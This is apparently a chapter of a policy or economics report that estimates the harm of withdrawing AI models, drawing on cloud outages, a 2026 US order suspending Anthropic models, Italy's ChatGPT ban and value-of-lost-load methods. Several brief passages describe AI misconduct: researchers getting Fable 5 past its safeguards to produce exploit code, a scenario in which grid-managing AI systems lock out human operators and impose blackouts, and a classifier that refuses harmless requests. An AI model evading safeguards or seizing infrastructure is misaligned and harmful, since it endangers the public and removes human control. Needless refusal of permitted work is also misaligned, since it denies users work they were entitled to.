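Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call centre went down, and two other large banks had delays or interruptions, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also went down, as did Careem, an app used across the Gulf for taxis and food deliveries. Careem moved to another region overnight and was back the next day. EnterpriseAM reported that Alaan, Hubpay and the delivery company Talabat also recovered within days by moving to AWS facilities elsewhere, while Abu Dhabi Commercial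 Bank's app was still down.

Christian describes the disruption as widespread and even global, but every affected company he names operates mainly in the Gulf. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) called it localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures. That seems more accurate, since a drone damages one building, while a software fault can stop services worldwide.

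Other customers took longer to move, or could not move at all. A consultant describes spending about a week moving a platform with millions of users from Bahrain to Europe by hand, because the automated tools had also failed. The account, *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”*, is an unsigned blog post, so it is weak evidence, but nothing in it is implausible. Christian writes that some government agencies, banks and health-care providers could not use working data centres abroad because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

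At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Bahrain had lost a second zone that month, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS said that most customers had already set up again in other regions, but it did not say how many had permanently lost data.

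Moving a service elsewhere also requires spare machines there. The chief executive of an AWS partner company told Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is, including capacity for inference. Careem needed ordinary servers, but if a government closed a very large AI data centre, the customers of harmless models in the same building might not find enough AI chips elsewhere.

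### Many customers, one supplier

Suppose a town has ten pharmacies, and each relies on a prescription system that fails one day in a thousand. If every pharmacy has a different supplier, a patient who finds one closed can walk to the next. If they all share a supplier, each pharmacy still closes only one day in a thousand, but all ten close on the same day. Sharing a supplier makes the town more dependent on the system because patients lose their nearest substitute when it fails.

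Leaving the large cloud suppliers is not an obvious remedy. InfoQ reports that after the October 2025 outage, engineers debated whether to spread their services over several regions or leave the public cloud. South Korea's government had its own data centre, and four weeks after a fire there, more than a third of its systems were still down. Amazon's customers in Virginia had waited less than a day. A fire is harder to recover from than a software fault, but the government would have recovered much faster with standby servers at its other two sites, whoever owned them.

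How long people waited depended heavily on what kind of backup they had. After drones destroyed machines it relied on, Careem was back in days because it had another region to move to, while much of South Korea's government took weeks to recover from a fire. Customers whose only copy was in an affected building never got their data back. These comparisons probably make recovery look easier than it was, because reporters tend to name large technology companies, which have engineers on call at night, and seldom follow up on small clinics.

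Careem could move to another region because nobody objected to its software, but officials would want to stop a dangerous AI model in every region. Measures that protect a service from accidents and attacks could make that harder. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. If it does, a drone strike or an order to close one building would stop less of the campus.

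## What happens when an AI model is withdrawn

Late on 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, three days after releasing them. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a model to be suspended for general users, although Italy had forced ChatGPT out of one country in 2023. AI services also fail quite often without a government order. In all these cases only the AI disappeared, so they test the hardship argument directly.

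### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When the US government learned of this, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

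The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

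Many requests to an AI model come from other companies' programs, such as a sales system that drafts replies to customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that such a program might pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors. Besides checking its own users' passports, Anthropic would therefore have had to know who was using its customers' software.

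Anthropic's other models kept running. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, confirms that customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the company's latest model for the general public until that week. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions used Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen as their default, sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and programs that asked for Fable 5 by name stopped getting answers.

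This is close to the hypothetical arrangement in *Idea*, in which a provider sends requests to an older model while it deals with a newer one. The switch was automatic for people using Anthropic's own apps, but a company whose program called Fable 5 had to find and change every call to it. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to check whether their own rules, their promises to customers or their regulators require them to test a substitute before using it. Getting permission might therefore take much longer than changing the code.

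### What customers and governments reported

The most serious reports came from Britain. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Al Carns, a member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals and financial firms had built the model into their work. Neither account names a hospital or describes harm to a patient, and three days is very little time to build anything into patient care. When ten members of the House of Lords discussed Britain's dependence on American AI on 16 June, none mentioned a particular service that had stopped, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

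The losses customers could document were mostly small sums of money. Many people had upgraded their subscriptions to try Fable 5. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June, but that some American customers were still waiting. Customers in the European Union had more success because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. Business customers had less protection. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow it to suspend a service that the law forbids and which exclude its liability for any resulting losses.

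More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the ban. They argued that the ban made it harder to find and repair faults in software, and that Anthropic's models were only slightly better than rival systems, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, which anyone could still use. The second argument weakens the first, because if the rivals were nearly as good, defenders could use them and lose little.

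Foreign governments were alarmed mainly about what might happen next time. The British government asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the episode to the financial crisis of 2008. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister of France, said that AI had become as essential as electricity and that others could unplug whatever they controlled. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, treated the cut-off as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

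Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before and that European businesses had no ready alternative to American models. He is right that no European model was ready to replace them, but businesses could still use every other American model that weekend. His point would apply if an order covered all American models.

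### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

The model was slightly harder to use when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests, to detect the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained about this and about refusals to answer basic biology questions, so for them part of the loss continued after the shutdown ended.

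### How much the case proves

IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted on 15 June that the immediate economic effect would be limited, because the models had only just come out and probably no European company had built its whole business on them. No reports from customers or governments contradict this. Firms had not had time to dismiss staff because of a three-day-old model or to forget how to work without it. People also still had the previous model, so the June shutdown is very weak evidence of what would happen if they lost all AI models, or if a firm lost one it had used for two years.

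Even after people have settled in with a new model, losing it may do less harm than its test scores suggest. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined code changes that programmers submitted on GitHub, a website for sharing software, with the help of Anthropic's programming tool. Its main analysis covers five times in 2026 when the tool moved to a newer model of the same family, and found that programmers did not get more work done after the change. The study covers only public projects, and programmers may use a better model to do the same work more carefully. But if an upgrade adds little to the amount of work done, going back one version should not reduce it much.

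The June episode is stronger evidence against the claim that *nobody will* switch off an AI model. Anthropic had recently applied to sell its shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion. It thought the order was a mistake but obeyed within hours. However, the officials who made the decision had nothing to lose by it, and a fallback kept most customers from complaining loudly. Neither would be true if the government had to withdraw models its own departments relied on.

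A longer interruption would also do a different kind of harm. Mondaq's example is an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to enter new clients' details, run the legal checks and send out the contracts. The practice could manage without new clients for a few days, but weeks or months without any could ruin it. Even nineteen days would be difficult unless someone in the office still knew how to do the agent's work.

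### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after changing its privacy notices and controls. People in neighbouring countries kept access throughout, which let economists separate the effect of the ban from the effects of other events.

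The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers produce 10 per cent less in April than in March, while French programmers produce 4 per cent less. Shared causes such as spring holidays would explain the French fall, and the ban would explain the other six percentage points in Italy. This holds only if output in both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

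The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first applied this approach to the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub. They found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Italian interest in tools that disguise a user's location also rose, so many people may have got round the block. The fall in output became the best-known evidence that workers had come to depend on ChatGPT within months.

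That result did not hold in its original form when Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 users. They found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of the Italians' work. *Beyond Code* (2025), which summarises their findings, notes one exception, which is that programmers closed fewer issues (entries in a project's list of faults and requests). Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes this as a sign that ChatGPT may have been holding them back. This is plausible because beginners are the least able to notice when a chatbot's code is wrong, but the study covers a short period and an early version of ChatGPT.

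*Beyond Code* also compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, and found that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by about 6.4 per cent. Without that gain, a programmer would lose a little more than one day's work in a month of 20 working days. An employer would notice this loss if it lasted, but it is much smaller than the sudden halving in the first study.

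Bertomeu and colleagues found that, during the ban, the shares of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9 per cent less than those of less exposed companies. The gap was wider among small and young companies. Work lost during the four-week ban cannot explain this gap. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, a month without any profit would reduce that value by only about half of one per cent. Investors may have feared that the ban would last for years or that other restrictions would follow. The exposed companies may also have had a bad month for some unrelated reason.

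### Outages as accidental experiments

AI services now break down often enough for researchers to study the interruptions. The internet measurement company Ookla counts a day as disrupted when users report at least ten times as many problems with a service as on a typical day. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla found six such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Anyone who depended on Claude in the strict sense of having no substitute ready would have been in serious trouble every two or three days, on average, that quarter.

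Because outages come without warning, researchers can compare what people do during one with what they do at other times. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* examines 21 full ChatGPT outages that occurred during American stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compares private investors' trading in every five-minute interval of an outage with their trading in the same interval on the previous five trading days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao had earlier found that people traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. This shows that some investors had been relying on it, but society loses little when someone delays a purchase until later in the day.

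The best evidence about ordinary work comes from a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to the people answering customers' messages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant raised productivity, most of all among new and less skilled workers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. They seem to have learned good answers by reading its suggestions. However, the outages were short, and the workers were still handling chats every day. If the AI had answered customers by itself, the workers would not have learned from it.

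In a small South Korean study of a longer absence, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy chatbot users to work without chatbots for four days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Their 200 entries describe delay and irritation. Web searches took longer than people remembered. One participant stopped polishing her English e-mails to her professor. Another, a private English teacher, rearranged her schedule or worked late because finding materials took so long. Several put tasks off until the study ended.

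They also found some advantages. People who worked through a problem by themselves understood it better and felt the result was their own, and two got better help from colleagues than they would have expected from a chatbot. None of this looks dangerous, but the study probably misses the people who would have struggled most. One student said she would have declined to take part if she had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Most participants were students, and all knew the chatbots would be back in four days.

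The number of hours AI saves does not show how much output would be lost without it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which people estimated how AI had changed the time they spent on their tasks and the amount they produced. The correlation between the two was 0.008, or practically zero. If someone uses AI to finish a report an hour early and spends that hour on something else, then without AI they would lose the hour but still write the report. People's own estimates may hide a real connection, but the result is a reason to distrust any calculation that treats every hour saved as an hour of production that would be lost without AI.

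Outages can cause other harm besides unfinished work. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* discusses a 34-hour ChatGPT outage. Many employees use free chatbots that their employers have prohibited, and when these fail, they look for replacements on their own. A criminal who offered them access to ChatGPT that day might easily have obtained their passwords. Their employers would also have had trouble planning for the outage, because they did not know anyone was using the service.

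### Do doctors lose their skill?

Withdrawing an AI model does more harm if people have become worse at the work while it was in use. The most cited study on this comes from Poland and concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark anything suspicious on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had worked with such a program did worse on days without it.

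Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the date of the examination decided whether the doctor had its help. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

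| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. In a thousand patients, doctors would have found adenomas in about 60 fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after accounting for differences in the patients' age, sex and other factors. They suggest that the doctors had grown used to the program's marks and had become less attentive without them.

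This reading calls for caution because nobody assigned patients at random to the months before and after, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became much busier, carrying out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The last row of the table shows that these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier, whereas doctors in randomised trials have generally found more with AI. A loss of skill large enough to outweigh the program's help could explain that, but so could heavier workloads or healthier patients, which would have lowered both of the later figures.

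Three months is also a short time for somebody who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. A doctor who knows that the AI will be back tomorrow may just concentrate less today. If so, the old detection rate could return soon after a permanent withdrawal. If the doctors had lost the skill, they would need to practise to regain it. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because the centres kept using AI.

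If the result is right and a government withdrew the program, doctors would miss adenomas in about 29 more patients per thousand, based on the two later rows. Some of those patients would develop cancer years later, and others would have the growth removed at their next examination. The harm would build up slowly, so a withdrawal that lasted a few weeks would cause very little of it.

### How far AI has spread, and into what

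The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and by the economist Alex Tabarrok. The survey counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each, so the share of the economy that uses AI is probably larger.

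Big companies have gone further with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A company is unlikely to depend on agents that don't affect its results, although one that has just replaced its staff with agents might notice the effect only when the agents stop working.

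In all of these figures, a model that drafts advertisements counts the same as one that keeps somebody alive. Surveys of hospitals and banks come a little closer to separating the two. The technology office of the US health department found that 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The most common use was to estimate which inpatients were at risk, and the use of AI for billing and scheduling was growing quickly. If the risk estimates stopped, nurses and doctors would still check on patients, but some patients might get treatment later than they should. Hospitals are therefore closer to depending on AI for risk estimates than for billing. But many of these programs are small statistical models, and withdrawing a chatbot like Claude would not stop them.

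The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in the same year. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, but they rated only 16 per cent of their uses as highly important, and only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In the rest, a person was still involved and might be able to take over if the AI failed. Both surveys are now two years old, which is a long time in this field, and the 2 per cent figure is the most likely to have grown.

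Comparable figures for the control rooms of electricity grids are hard to find. A grid operator may use AI to forecast the next day's demand. Losing it would make the forecast less accurate and the grid more expensive to run that day. The consequences would be very different for an operator who let AI open and close the switches. Trial runs without AI, of the kind Langdon Winner proposed, would show how well the staff could manage.

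### What people would accept to go without AI

Another way to measure what people would lose is to offer them money to give it up. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked a sample of Americans to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment, which varied from person to person. If most people accept $200 but few accept $20, the typical value of a month's use is somewhere in between, and with enough answers the economists can estimate the average.

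Their average, published in August 2025, was $98 a month. Multiplied by twelve months and about 82 million regular users, this comes to roughly $97 billion for the United States in 2024. Most of that value would not appear in official economic figures, because people mostly used the free versions. The method is useful because it can count what people would lose if a free chatbot were withdrawn.

When people are asked how much they would need to be paid to give up a service, their budget doesn't limit their answer. Somebody with $50 in the bank can ask for $5,000 to give up a chatbot but couldn't pay that much to keep it. People also generally ask for more to part with something than they would pay to get it. In a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, but few people would pay a search company anything close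 to that. Survey respondents also have little reason to answer carefully unless the researchers hold some of them to their choice and check that they stay off the service.

Each person in such a survey also imagines giving up AI alone, whereas a shutdown would take it from everyone. That could make the loss larger, because nobody could ask a colleague to put a question to a chatbot for them. It could also make the loss smaller, because nobody would fall behind people who still use AI. One of the South Korean students said that people who don't use chatbots are the only ones losing out, so part of the payment he would want is for falling behind the others.

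The figure of $98 a month also does not measure how much people depend on AI. It includes the value of pleasure, habit and convenience, and it leaves out everyone who benefits from AI without using it. A patient who has never used a chatbot would need no payment to give one up, even if the hospital relied on the same AI model to decide whom to treat first.

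## Estimating what a shutdown would cost

Economists have estimated the cost of power cuts for decades, because electricity companies need to know how much to spend on preventing them. They have far less experience estimating the cost of losing AI, so they have to borrow methods from research on power cuts and fill the gaps with assumptions.

### The value of a lost megawatt-hour

The usual measure is the value of lost load, the estimated economic loss from each unit of electricity that people want and do not get. Multiplying it by the missing electricity gives the cost of a power cut:

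cost = E × V

Here E is the missing electricity in megawatt-hours and V is the value of lost load in dollars per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour is roughly what 560 Texas homes use in an hour. If a town goes without 500 megawatt-hours and V is $10,000, the cut costs $5 million.

One way to find V is to ask people. For Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), a consultancy surveyed electricity customers in Texas on behalf of the state's grid operator. It asked households whether they would pay a certain fee to an imaginary company that could keep their power on during a single outage. Those who accepted a low fee then saw a higher one, and those who refused a high fee saw a lower one. The answers of about 3,000 households suggest that an average home would pay $7.03 to avoid an hour without power. The home would otherwise have used about 1.8 kilowatt-hours in that hour, so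 V for households is just under $4,000 per megawatt-hour.

Businesses estimated directly what an outage would cost them in lost sales, spoiled goods and idle staff. The rounded results, in dollars per megawatt-hour, are for a cut that begins without warning on a weekday afternoon:

| Length of cut | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 667,000 | 22,700 | 35,700 |
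| 4 hours | 2,000 | 253,000 | 8,100 | 13,300 |
| 8 hours | 1,400 | 196,000 | 6,500 | 10,400 |
| 16 hours | 1,100 | 239,000 | 9,500 | 13,600 |

The figure for small businesses is so high because they use very little electricity. A café that uses three kilowatt-hours in an hour and expects to lose $2,000 has a V of about $667,000 per megawatt-hour. For most customers, V falls as the cut gets longer. Much of the harm comes at the start, when work and machines stop, and a longer cut spreads that harm over more megawatt-hours.

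These figures are less exact than they look. The margin of error for the one-hour average runs from about $25,000 to $53,000. Only 3.4 per cent of invited households and 1.2 per cent of invited businesses completed the survey. Brattle adjusted the results for income, location and other characteristics, but could not adjust for people who answered because they worry about power cuts more than others do.

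Economists can also work out V from production data. If an industry produces $50 billion a year with 10 million megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour supports $5,000 of output. Official statistics count little of what households produce at home, so economists put a price on the leisure time that a power cut disrupts. The consultancy CEPA used this method for the European Union's energy regulators because comparable public data exist for every member state. It used surveys only to refine its assumptions and to test the effects of a power cut's duration and of advance notice. Economists using this method assume that output falls in proportion to the missing electricity, but a factory may stop completely or make up the work later.

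V varies greatly between customers. Ecorys' *Determining the 'Value of Lost Load' of Electricity in the Netherlands* puts the Dutch average at about €69,000, with small and medium-sized industrial firms near €20,000 and transport companies above €100,000. The British network company Electricity North West reports that losses also vary by season and time of day, although Britain used a single value of £16,000 for everybody. The Texas survey found no substantial difference between summer and winter, perhaps because both can be dangerous there.

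Advance warning lowers V, but not by much. Matsubara, Mae and Matsuhashi (2025) found that Japanese households valued avoiding a two-hour summer outage about a tenth less if they could predict it. In Texas, a warning reduced what a household would pay to avoid a cut by $1.65, which was nearly a quarter of the value for a one-hour cut but only a twentieth for a sixteen-hour cut. Thirty-eight per cent of Texas households needed at least a day's notice for it to help them much. A government that cuts the power an hour after discovering a dangerous AI system should therefore expect its warning to save almost nothing.

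### Three months of blackouts

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the value of lost load to estimate the cost of a disaster caused by AI systems. In its scenario, AI systems that manage electricity grids impose increasingly long blackouts and lock out the human operators. The playbook assumes that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months. It values each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at $10,000 to $15,000, a range taken from Brattle's results for cuts of eight to sixteen hours.

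Their consumption figures are for 2023, but newer ones are available. Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025) gives official forecasts of 2025 sales to households, commercial customers and industry that add up to 4,057 terawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. For Europe, Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar panels generated 369 terawatt-hours in 2025, which was 13 per cent of the EU's electricity according to a summary by REGlobal. The total was therefore about 2,800 terawatt-hours. A quarter of each annual figure covers three months:

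| | 5% unmet | 15% unmet |
|---|---|---|
| United States (1,014 TWh in three months) | 50.7 TWh | 152.1 TWh |
| European Union (700 TWh in three months) | 35.0 TWh | 105.0 TWh |
| Total | 85.7 million MWh | 257.1 million MWh |
| Value per megawatt-hour | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost | $0.86 trillion | $3.86 trillion |
| Cost according to Stix and colleagues | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The midpoint is $2.36 trillion, about 4 per cent above the $2.26 trillion in the *Playbook*. The *Playbook* misprints its lower figure, $0.82 trillion, as "$0.82 billion", but its midpoint is correct. American consumption is still rising, and the US Energy Information Administration expects the country to generate 2.6 per cent more electricity in 2026 than in 2025 (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026), so a calculation for this year would be slightly higher still.

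Newer consumption figures hardly change the result, but the way the blackouts are shared out could change it a great deal. If a 5 per cent shortfall meant that every customer lost power for about eight hours once a week, three months of it would cost about $0.9 trillion at Brattle's eight-hour value. If it meant 72 minutes without power every day, the same amount of missing electricity would cost $3.1 trillion at the one-hour value. The survey was about single, unexpected cuts, however, and people would adjust their days to a regular timetable.

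American economic output offers a rough check. Stix and colleagues put it at $29.18 trillion in 2024, or about $7,200 for every megawatt-hour sold. If 15 per cent of the electricity were cut for three months and output fell by 15 per cent over that time, the country would lose $1.1 trillion. In the high case, which uses $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the American share is $2.3 trillion. Some of the difference is justified, because cold homes and spoiled food do not show up in output. But firms that knew the timetable would move shifts and buy generators, so $15,000 is probably too high for three months of rolling blackouts. If instead the same 15 per cent of people had no power for the whole three months, $15,000 could be much too low, since no survey has measured an outage like that.

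The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the cost of a power cut that a government orders to stop an AI system, because losses such as spoiled food are the same whoever cuts the power. Suppose a government cuts off a region that uses a twentieth of America's electricity for three days, long enough for a data centre with two days' diesel to stop. The region would go without about 1.7 million megawatt-hours. At Brattle's value per megawatt-hour for a sixteen-hour cut, the longest in its main results, that would cost about $23 billion. Cutting off the whole country for one day would cost about $150 billion, nearly twice the country's daily output.

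The value also depends on which customers lose power. Large factories connected directly to the high-voltage network usually keep their power when Texas has to disconnect customers. Leaving them out of the average raises the one-hour value from about $35,700 to $61,400 per megawatt-hour, because they lose less per megawatt-hour than other customers. A government that spared heavy industry would therefore do less total damage but more per megawatt-hour cut.

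The *Playbook* also estimates the cost of shutting down AI itself, at $16.7 trillion. It uses a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies run by AI have taken over so much production that an orderly shutdown brings "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues assumed that the shutdown would do as much damage as the first three years of the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15 per cent, and applied that percentage to today's output of $111.3 trillion. They call the figure conservative because it covers only one such fall, not decades of them. However, the estimate rests on an analogy with the Depression and applies to a world in which AI already does most of the production.

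### A week without AI services

For a shutdown today, a more useful question is what people would lose if every AI provider in the world switched off its models for a week and everything else kept running. Nobody has measured this, but a rough estimate needs only three quantities:

loss = (R + S) × (1 − p)

R is what customers pay for AI in a week, S is what the services are worth to them beyond that payment, and p is the share of the work that people do later.

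Providers' revenue gives R. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's was above $65 billion. Adding $15 billion for all other providers brings the total to about $150 billion a year, or $2.9 billion a week. The $15 billion is a guess and could be much too low, because companies such as Google sell AI as part of other products.

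S is harder to estimate. A service is worth at least its price to the customers who buy it, but many would pay more if they had to, and free users pay nothing. Economists asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI, and the answers implied a value of $97 billion a year, or about $1.9 billion a week, in the United States alone. For comparison, American households paid an average of 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, according to the EIA, while the Texas survey put the value of lost supply at about 24 times that price for a one-hour outage and nearly seven times for a sixteen-hour outage. The estimate below assumes that AI is worth two, four or eleven times what customers pay for it.

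The evidence on p comes from a few small studies. Private investors traded less while ChatGPT was down, and several of the South Korean diary-keepers put tasks off until they had their chatbots back. The middle case assumes people catch up on half of the work.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers pay in a week (R) | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Value above price (S) | $2.9 billion | $8.7 billion | $29.0 billion |
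| Share of work postponed (p) | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Loss | $1.7 billion | $5.8 billion | $25.5 billion |

The middle figure is about a quarter of one per cent of what the world produces in a week. Apart from the three quantities in the formula, it relies on these assumptions:

- People use AI equally in every week of the year, so a shutdown in the last week of the tax season costs no more than one in August.
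- Nobody runs a model on their own computers as a fallback. Some companies do, which would reduce the loss.
- Work that people do later costs them nothing extra. In practice some would pay overtime, which would increase the loss.
- No service that protects life or safety stops because of the shutdown.
- The models come back at full strength on the eighth day. After its outage in October 2025, Amazon needed almost 12 more hours to restore normal service, so this is optimistic.

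The value of the service to customers already includes what they pay for it, so adding the providers' lost income to the estimated loss would count those payments twice.

The estimate is most sensitive to S. An accountancy practice might pay $500 a month for an agent that signs up all its new clients, and lose $20,000 in a week without it. If many firms are in that position, even the high case is too low. The figure would also rise every year as firms dismiss the people who used to do the work, even if the price of AI stayed the same.

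### Why data centres' electricity is a poor guide

A shortcut that skips all these assumptions is to multiply the electricity that data centres use by the value of lost load. If data centres use 5 per cent of America's electricity, they use about 3.9 million megawatt-hours a week. At the sixteen-hour value of about $13,600 per megawatt-hour, losing them for a week would cost $53 billion in the United States alone, nine times the middle estimate for AI services worldwide.

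That calculation treats a data centre as an average Texas electricity user. The average includes cafés and clinics, which lose a lot of money per megawatt-hour because they use so little electricity. A data centre uses far more, and only part of it goes to answering customers' requests to AI models. Brattle's respondents were also imagining that everything in their own building had stopped, whereas someone who loses a chatbot still has lights, a telephone and a computer.

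The grid-wide value can also understate the loss, because a model's electricity use doesn't indicate how much people depend on it. A rack of servers that draws 100 kilowatts uses about 17 megawatt-hours in a week. At the grid-wide value, that loss would be $230,000. If the model on that rack sets medication doses for a hundred hospitals that have no fallback, the real loss would be many times larger.

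### How losses spread between industries

The Texas survey and the estimate for AI services cover only customers' own losses, while input-output models also cover the losses that spread from those customers to others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these models in the 1930s from tables of what each industry buys from every other.

Suppose accountants lose $100 million of work because their AI agents have stopped. For every dollar of work, they normally buy 20 cents' worth of office services, so office-service firms lose $20 million. Those firms spend 10 cents of every dollar on accountants, who therefore lose another $2 million, which costs the office-service firms a further $400,000, and so on. The rounds shrink quickly and add up to about $122 million. With hundreds of industries, economists calculate all the rounds at once:

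x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

Here d lists the initial losses, A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number one), and x lists the final loss of sales in each industry. The accountants' $100 million already includes the $20 million they would have paid the office-service firms, so calculating how much income society has lost requires subtracting such purchases first.

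Input-output models tend to overestimate the knock-on losses from a short shutdown because they assume that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. During a shutdown, accountants may do urgent work by hand, and office-service firms may find other customers or catch up the following week. Brattle mentions similar responses to power cuts, such as temporarily switching to work that needs less electricity, and notes that they are hard to capture.

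Estimates of what a shutdown would cost can miss the most important losses. The usual calculation traces losses from customers to their suppliers. If an accounting firm could not work, the calculation would count the office cleaning it cancels, but not the wages that several hundred people go without because the firm could not run the payroll. More elaborate models let firms switch suppliers as prices change, but they can make switching look easier than it would be in the first week.

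### What the money figures leave out

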